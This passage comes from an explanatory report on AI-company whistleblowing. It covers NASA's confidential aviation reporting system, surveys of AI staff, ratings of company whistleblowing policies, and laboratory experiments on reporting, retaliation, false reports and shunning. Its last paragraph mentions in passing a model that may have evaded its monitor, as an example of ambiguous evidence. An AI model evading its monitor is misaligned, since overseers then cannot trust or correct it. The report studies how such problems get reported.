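3. NASA shares the anonymised account with the FAA and the industry, and sends out alerts about urgent hazards.
4. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, the reporter can produce the slip and normally avoids a fine or suspension.

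This immunity applies only if the reporter filed within ten days and had no FAA violation in the previous five years. It does not cover deliberate acts, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and the FAA can still record that a violation took place. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

NASA receives about 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since 1976. It says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The total does not measure how often errors happen, because people choose whether to report and some report mainly to get immunity. But the volume is good evidence that aviation workers trust the system, which now lets every airline learn about narrow escapes like the United crew's.

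An AI version of NASA's reporting system could also have one body receive reports and another punish companies. The immunity would transfer less well, because most people who write to NASA describe a mistake, often their own, and need protection from a regulator. An AI insider is more likely to report an executive's deliberate decision, such as shortening a test to meet a launch date, and needs protection from being fired by an employer, which a receipt like NASA's would not provide.

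Anonymity is also harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, told The Cognitive Revolution that perhaps a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to notice the most serious AI risks. Removing the name from a report does little to protect an engineer if only six people run the test it describes, whereas an airline pilot is one of many thousands. A similar reporting system for AI would probably work best for faults that many teams encounter, such as monitoring software that fails without warning. Companies could learn from one another's near misses without anyone having to accuse a manager.

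### What AI company staff say

Koch also gave early results from an anonymous survey that AIWI ran among frontier company staff in 2025. Of the respondents, 55% worked at a company that claimed to have a whistleblowing policy, but they did not know the policy existed or where to find it. Most had received no training. None was confident that a government would understand a concern and act on it.

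About half of respondents had little confidence that they could judge whether something they saw was a serious risk. That doubt matters legally because California's SB 53 protects only people who have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. One respondent expected reports to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider told AIWI that taking a course on internal whistleblowing would automatically alert managers, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*.

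AIWI distributed the survey through its own contacts and later through a public call, and Koch did not report the number of respondents. People who distrust their employer may have been more willing to respond. In a hypothetical company where 200 of 1,000 staff distrust its channels, if 30% of those 200 and 5% of the other 800 respond, 60 of the 100 respondents will be distrustful, and distrust will look three times as common as it is. The survey could also understate distrust if frightened staff avoid surveys about whistleblowing.

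The survey's most reliable result is that over 90% of respondents could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, even though AIWI, which ran the survey, is one. People in AIWI's network should know more about such organisations than their colleagues, so awareness across the industry was probably even lower. Awareness may have improved since, because SB 53 now requires companies to tell covered staff their rights.

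*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a Movchan Agency survey released in October 2026. Of the AI workers surveyed, 82% had kept quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

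The 82% result is less striking than it looks, partly because the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety. An engineer who didn't challenge an optimistic sales figure would count as silent. "AI workers" may also include many people who don't work on or near frontier models. Silence was about as common among the MBA students in Morrison and Milliken's much older research, so the result may describe workplaces in general. The reasons for staying silent are more informative. Equity and the small number of employers are pressures one would expect among AI staff, and a law against dismissal does not remove the fear of being blacklisted.

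AIWI is now running a more careful survey with Coventry University, open to staff at six frontier companies. To confirm that respondents work at these companies without learning who they are, AIWI plans to ask questions that only an insider could answer and check for contradictory replies. It promises to collect no metadata, but also says it will monitor metadata on how people complete the survey to catch impostors. This inconsistency might deter cautious engineers from taking part. If AIWI repeats the survey with the same wording and compares the companies, the results could help show whether the 2026 dismissals at OpenAI had the claimed chilling effect.

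### Ratings of company policies

In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to have published its whistleblowing policy. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology. A year later, Anthropic had also published its policy, and OpenAI had updated its own. When the campaign group AIWI asked companies to publish their policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

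The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scores nine companies' policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, drawn mostly from international standards. The table shows some of the scores for the five American companies.

| Does the policy provide for this? | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous two-way contact with investigators | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
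| Written confirmation within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for going to the media if other channels fail | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for reporting AI risks to outside safety bodies and regulators | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks for retaliation for a year afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Measurement of outcomes, including retaliation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average for the whole policy | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

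The top three averages are too close to rank. A zero can also mean that the institute found no information, so the scores partly measure how much a company discloses. Google scored well largely because of its answers to the institute's questionnaire, but it has no public policy that outsiders could use to check those answers.

The individual scores are more useful. OpenAI scored zero on protecting staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, less than four months before OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute partly about their contacts with such bodies. The score does not show that the dismissals were retaliation, but outsiders had already noticed the gap in the policy.

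A company with a good policy can also treat critics harshly. Meta's average is not far below the leaders', but the company has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir, and she faces $50,000 for each breach. The Future of Life Institute therefore rates companies' records separately from their policies, though these records come from public cases and have the same bias as any other collection of such cases.

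None of the nine companies earned a point for measuring whether its whistleblowing system works. Some companies in other industries publish such figures. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% released statistics on whistleblowing cases.

The institute suggests that a company should be able to publish an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A company-wide average could hide fear among the staff whose answers matter most. At a company of 3,000, if all 100 members of the safety team were afraid to speak, the average would fall by only slightly more than three points. The company would have to report the safety team's answers separately, and because the team is so small, the survey method would have to protect each respondent even from a manager who sees the replies.

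## Experiments on reporting and punishment

The number of reports is a poor measure of whether a whistleblower protection law works, because the law may both encourage people to report and deter managers from misconduct. Field records seldom separate the two effects, as Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) point out in *Whistleblower Protection*. In a laboratory, researchers know about every offence, including the unreported ones, and can change one rule at a time. They can also ask participants beforehand what they would do if the employer cheated and if she did not, which shows who would stay silent in each case.

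### An unethical request

For *On the dynamics of disobedience* (2017), Bocchiaro and Zimbardo paid students at the University of Palermo €4 each to take part in what they called a study of persuasive writing. A psychologist described invented isolation research to each student. He said he had kept people in complete isolation for 24 hours, that all of them had panicked, and that he had carried on when some asked him to stop. He said he now wanted to isolate students for 72 hours, and that his career mattered more to him than their safety. He asked each participant to write an enthusiastic recruitment message that left out the risks.

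Only 21% of the students refused. When the researchers described the same scene to another 100 students, 86% said they would refuse. Part of the gap may come from the question, since asking people what they would do hints that something is wrong. Surveys that ask employees whether they would report a danger have the same weakness.

An earlier version, with 149 students at a Dutch university, also let them report the psychologist to an ethics committee by ticking a box on a form and putting it in a mailbox. Of these students, 77% wrote the message, 14% refused and 9% reported him. Another 138 people were asked to predict what they would do, and only 4% expected to write the message.

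Fear of losing money explains little of the obedience in Palermo, because the psychologist had paid the students at the start and they knew they could leave and keep the money. They went along with a stranger who had almost no power over them, whereas the earlier model of an insider's decision treats silence as a response to expected losses. An institution could therefore abolish retaliation and still hear from only a minority of the people who see something wrong.

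Students were much more likely to refuse when others refused with them. When two actresses posing as students objected and refused in the same room, 76% of the real students refused too. When the psychologist only mentioned that the previous student had refused, 26% did, which is not reliably different from 21%. The conditions also differed in other ways, since there were two actresses but only one absent student, and the actresses kept voicing their disapproval. Still, the results suggest that two objectors in an engineer's own meeting would encourage her more than news of a resignation at another company. Some students may have refused out of conformity rather than courage, since one admitted that they would have written the message if the two women had not opposed it.

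### Protection and false reports

None of those students faced a boss who could dismiss them. Mechtenberg and colleagues built that threat into a game with 600 participants at the University of Hamburg. A journal published a revised version of their study in 2020. Sessions normally had 30 rounds, and in each round the computer put participants into new groups of four: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander who could only lose. A round went as follows.

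1. The employer decides whether to break a rule. Breaking it earns her 50 points and costs the bystander 70.
2. The employee decides whether to report her.
3. The prosecutor sees only whether a report has arrived, and decides whether to pay 20 points for an investigation, which reveals the truth. A guilty employer pays a fine of 60, and the bystander's loss shrinks to 50.
4. The employer decides whether to dismiss the employee, unless the rules protect him.

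Half the employees were productive and half were weak. A productive employee earned the employer 80 points, a weak one 30, and a replacement 70, so an employer who cared only about points would keep every productive employee and dismiss every weak one.

This design measures retaliation far more cleanly than a personnel file can. Without protection, employers dismissed 30% of productive employees who reported and 1% of those who didn't, even though they lost 10 points for each of these dismissals. They dismissed 99% of weak employees who reported and 97% of those who didn't, so an outsider who saw a weak employee dismissed just after reporting would learn almost nothing about the employer's motive.

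The researchers then varied what an employee had to do to be protected from dismissal. In the table, a report is true if the employer had broken the rule and false if she had not.

| | No protection | Any report protects | Protected if the prosecutor investigates | Protected if the investigation confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak employees who made a true report | 76% | 97% | 90% | 92% |
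| Productive employees who made a true report | 64% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| Weak employees who made a false report | 23% | 81% | 72% | 19% |
| Productive employees who made a false report | 14% | 38% | 27% | 5% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% | 79% |
| Employers of weak employees who broke the rule | 38% | 39% | 31% | 20% |
| Employers of productive employees who broke the rule | 42% | 56% | 56% | 46% |

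Protecting every report led far more employees to report real offences, but it increased false reports even more. The share of reports that were true fell from 71% without protection to 58% with it.

Prosecutors noticed. Investigating a guilty employer left a prosecutor 10 points better off than ignoring her, while investigating an innocent one wasted 20. If *p* is the chance that a report is true, a prosecutor who cares only about points should investigate when

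10 × *p* > 20 × (1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above two-thirds. The figure of 71% is just over that line and 58% is under it. Many prosecutors still investigated, apparently because they cared about the bystander. After a report, those who had split money equally with a stranger in a separate game were 27 percentage points more likely to investigate than those who had kept it all. Even so, trust wore away during the session. Prosecutors investigated 73% of reports in the first ten rounds and 57% in the last ten, while weak employees' false reports rose from 77% to 90%.

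The chance that an offence was both reported and investigated is the reporting rate multiplied by the investigation rate. For weak employees, it was about 71% without protection and 63% when any report protected them. For productive employees, it fell slightly, from 60% to 58%. Employees reported more often, but the authority investigated reports less often, so detection did not improve. Rule-breaking by employers rose from 42% to 56%, which could be due to chance, but there was no sign of the fall that theory had predicted.

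Protecting only confirmed reports worked best in the game, because it kept nearly all the true reports and removed most of the false ones. But Mechtenberg and colleagues do not recommend it as a policy, because real whistleblowers may wait years for a court to confirm their claims, and investigators make mistakes. In another version of the game, where investigations missed 30% of real offences, true reports fell only slightly, but rule-breaking rose from 20% to 32% among employers of weak employees and from 46% to 65% among employers of productive ones.

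### How reliable a report has to be

This is the strongest experimental evidence that generous protection will produce false alarms, though the experiment's design accounts for part of the result. Half the employees faced almost certain dismissal in every round unless they reported. A report made dismissal impossible, whereas California's SB 53 lets a company dismiss an employee who has reported if the reasons are unrelated. Employees faced no penalty for lying. Each report was only a yes or no, so the prosecutor could not ask for a log file or notice that the story made no sense.

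Productive employees made false reports too, not just desperate ones. They almost never lost their jobs if they kept quiet, yet 38% of them made false reports when any report brought protection. Of the 44 people who played this part with an innocent employer, 16 never made a false report and 10 always did. Those 10 were more averse to risk on average, so they may have seen a false report as a precaution with no downside for them. If only 5% of employees had been weak, about 40% of employees would still have reported an innocent employer.

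The prosecutor's threshold is less likely to carry over to AI. An investigation is generally worthwhile when the chance that the report is true, multiplied by the value of catching a real problem, exceeds the cost of investigating. Suppose an inquiry into an AI model costs $200,000 and would prevent $100 million of damage if the report is right. The inquiry is worth its cost if the report has more than a 0.2% chance of being true, so a fall from 71% to 58% would hardly matter to a regulator who cared about the public.

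More reports would make a regulator with few staff less effective if a smaller share of them were true. An office that can investigate 50 reports a year, and has to pick them at random, will find about 36 real problems when 71% of reports are true but only 29 when 58% are. Sorting reports before investigating them would help, but it requires people who can tell a worrying test result from a harmless one. A legislature that widens protection without paying for such people may get something close to the Hamburg result.

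### Rewards and public approval

In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) studied what an insider might gain from reporting, in money or public esteem, rather than how protection limits losses. They put 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, into firms of one manager and two employees, with six other people in each session playing the public. A manager could break the law to double a fund that the firm shared, so the employees also profited, but each member of the public lost 2 units. Reporting the offence cost an employee 5 units and the manager 14.

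The researchers varied three things. Some employees were paid 10 units for reporting, which turned their loss of 5 into a gain of 5. Some knew that members of the public could send them a smiling or frowning face. In some sessions, the public did not know that the manager's offence cost them money. The table shows the share of employees willing to report.

| | No reward, no faces | Reward, no faces | Faces, no reward | Faces and reward |
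|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of the harm | 19% | 59% | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of the harm | 23% | 21% | 18% | 57% |

Rewards greatly increased reporting in three of the four comparisons, though the net gain was only $2.50. They did not weaken the effect of public approval, although people who think payment makes reporting less moral might expect them to. Rewards had no effect in the fourth comparison, where the public knew of the harm but could not comment, and Butler and colleagues can only guess why. Each percentage is based on 20 to 34 people, so a single odd result may not mean much.

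The faces are more relevant to insiders who speak publicly. In the sessions where the public was unaware of the harm, the prospect of being judged cut reporting by about 16 percentage points. Employees seem to have expected strangers to see them as disloyal, but over 70% of the public in those sessions sent a smiling face, and only 4% across all the sessions sent a frown. People who knew that the offence had cost them money sent fewer smiles, perhaps because they were annoyed with the whole firm. Only 78 people could send faces, which is too few to establish how the public regards whistleblowers, but the results suggest that insiders may overestimate its hostility.

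Many AI hazards resemble the hidden harm in this game, because members of the public don't feel any loss when a company skips a safety test. If the Santa Barbara result holds for such cases, an engineer who must give her name is less likely to report than one who can stay anonymous, even if nobody at the company would punish her.

### Groups that shun people who report

Colleagues may judge people who report wrongdoing more harshly than the public does. Reuben and Stephenson (2012), in *Nobody Likes a Rat*, put 192 students into small groups and gave each a random sum in every round. Students could claim more than they had received, and the others in their group could see when they lied. A single report triggered an inspection, and everyone in the group who had lied paid a fine of three times the amount they had overstated. Reporting earned no reward, and the lies did not reduce other members'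 earnings.

Every three rounds, each group of three lost one member at random. In half the experiment, the computer placed these people in new groups. In the other half, they could join a group only if all its members agreed, and anyone left out earned nothing for the next three rounds. Before voting, members could see whether a candidate had reported anyone.

Members voted against 70% of the candidates who had reported someone and 48% of those who had not. If two members vote independently, a candidate who has reported someone has about a 9% chance of getting into their group, compared with about 27% for one who has not. Members who had never lied also rejected reporters more often. Reuben and Stephenson suggest that honest people may expect to be tempted to lie one day and prefer not to have a reporter watching. Only 30% of votes on candidates whose claims looked suspiciously high went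 against them.

Students who saw a lie reported it 17% of the time when groups chose their members, compared with 32% when the computer chose. About a fifth of the groups that could choose became completely dishonest after the first vote, but none of the others did. Lying was also profitable in the groups that could choose, and those who reported most earned the least.

The difference appeared before anyone had been turned away. In the first three rounds, students who knew that votes were coming lied 52% of the time, compared with 34% for those who did not face a vote. Students seem to have inferred from the rules alone what to expect.

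Researchers who want to work on frontier AI have few possible employers, and teams often have a say in hiring. Even careful, honest teams might prefer another candidate to a researcher known for reporting a former employer, without any executive ordering a blacklist. The experiment may exaggerate this reluctance because the lies in it hurt no colleagues, so reporting them protected nobody. A team might be more welcoming to someone who had stopped a dangerous release.

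### From the laboratory to an AI company

Participants earned an average of €21 in Hamburg and $29 in Santa Barbara, whereas an AI engineer who reports a concern may risk millions of dollars in equity, a visa and a career. The small stakes could bias the results either way, because participants had little to lose by reporting an offence or by lying about one. The differences between rules are therefore better evidence than the percentages. It is reasonable to expect more false reports at an AI company if any report guaranteed a job, but not to predict that 81% of weak employees would make them.

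Most of the participants were also strangers who would not have to work together afterwards. In *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, Wallmeier and Promann (2025) give an employee the chance to report a manager for embezzlement, then have the two play a game in which both can gain if they trust each other. Some employees have immunity, which prevents the manager from taking money from them for reporting her, and others have anonymity. These protect against different things. Under immunity, a manager can still stop cooperating with an employee she may not punish, just as a law against dismissal cannot make her share information with him or offer him the next good project.

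The largest gap between these experiments and AI cases is in what people report. In all the experiments the offence was plain to the person who saw it, and in Hamburg an investigation could establish the truth. An AI insider often has a forecast instead. If 100 engineers at different companies each correctly report a 10% chance that their company's model will cause serious harm, about ten of the models will cause it. A rule that protected only confirmed reports would leave the other 90 or so engineers unprotected even though their estimates were correct, and a regulator who counted their reports as false alarms would learn to ignore later ones.

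A closer test would show participants evidence that only sometimes indicates danger, such as a log in which a model may or may not have evaded its monitor. Some participants would first watch a colleague lose money for reporting. The researchers would know how often each kind of log indicates danger, so they could see whether the punishment mostly deterred people from reporting weak evidence or also deterred them from reporting strong evidence.
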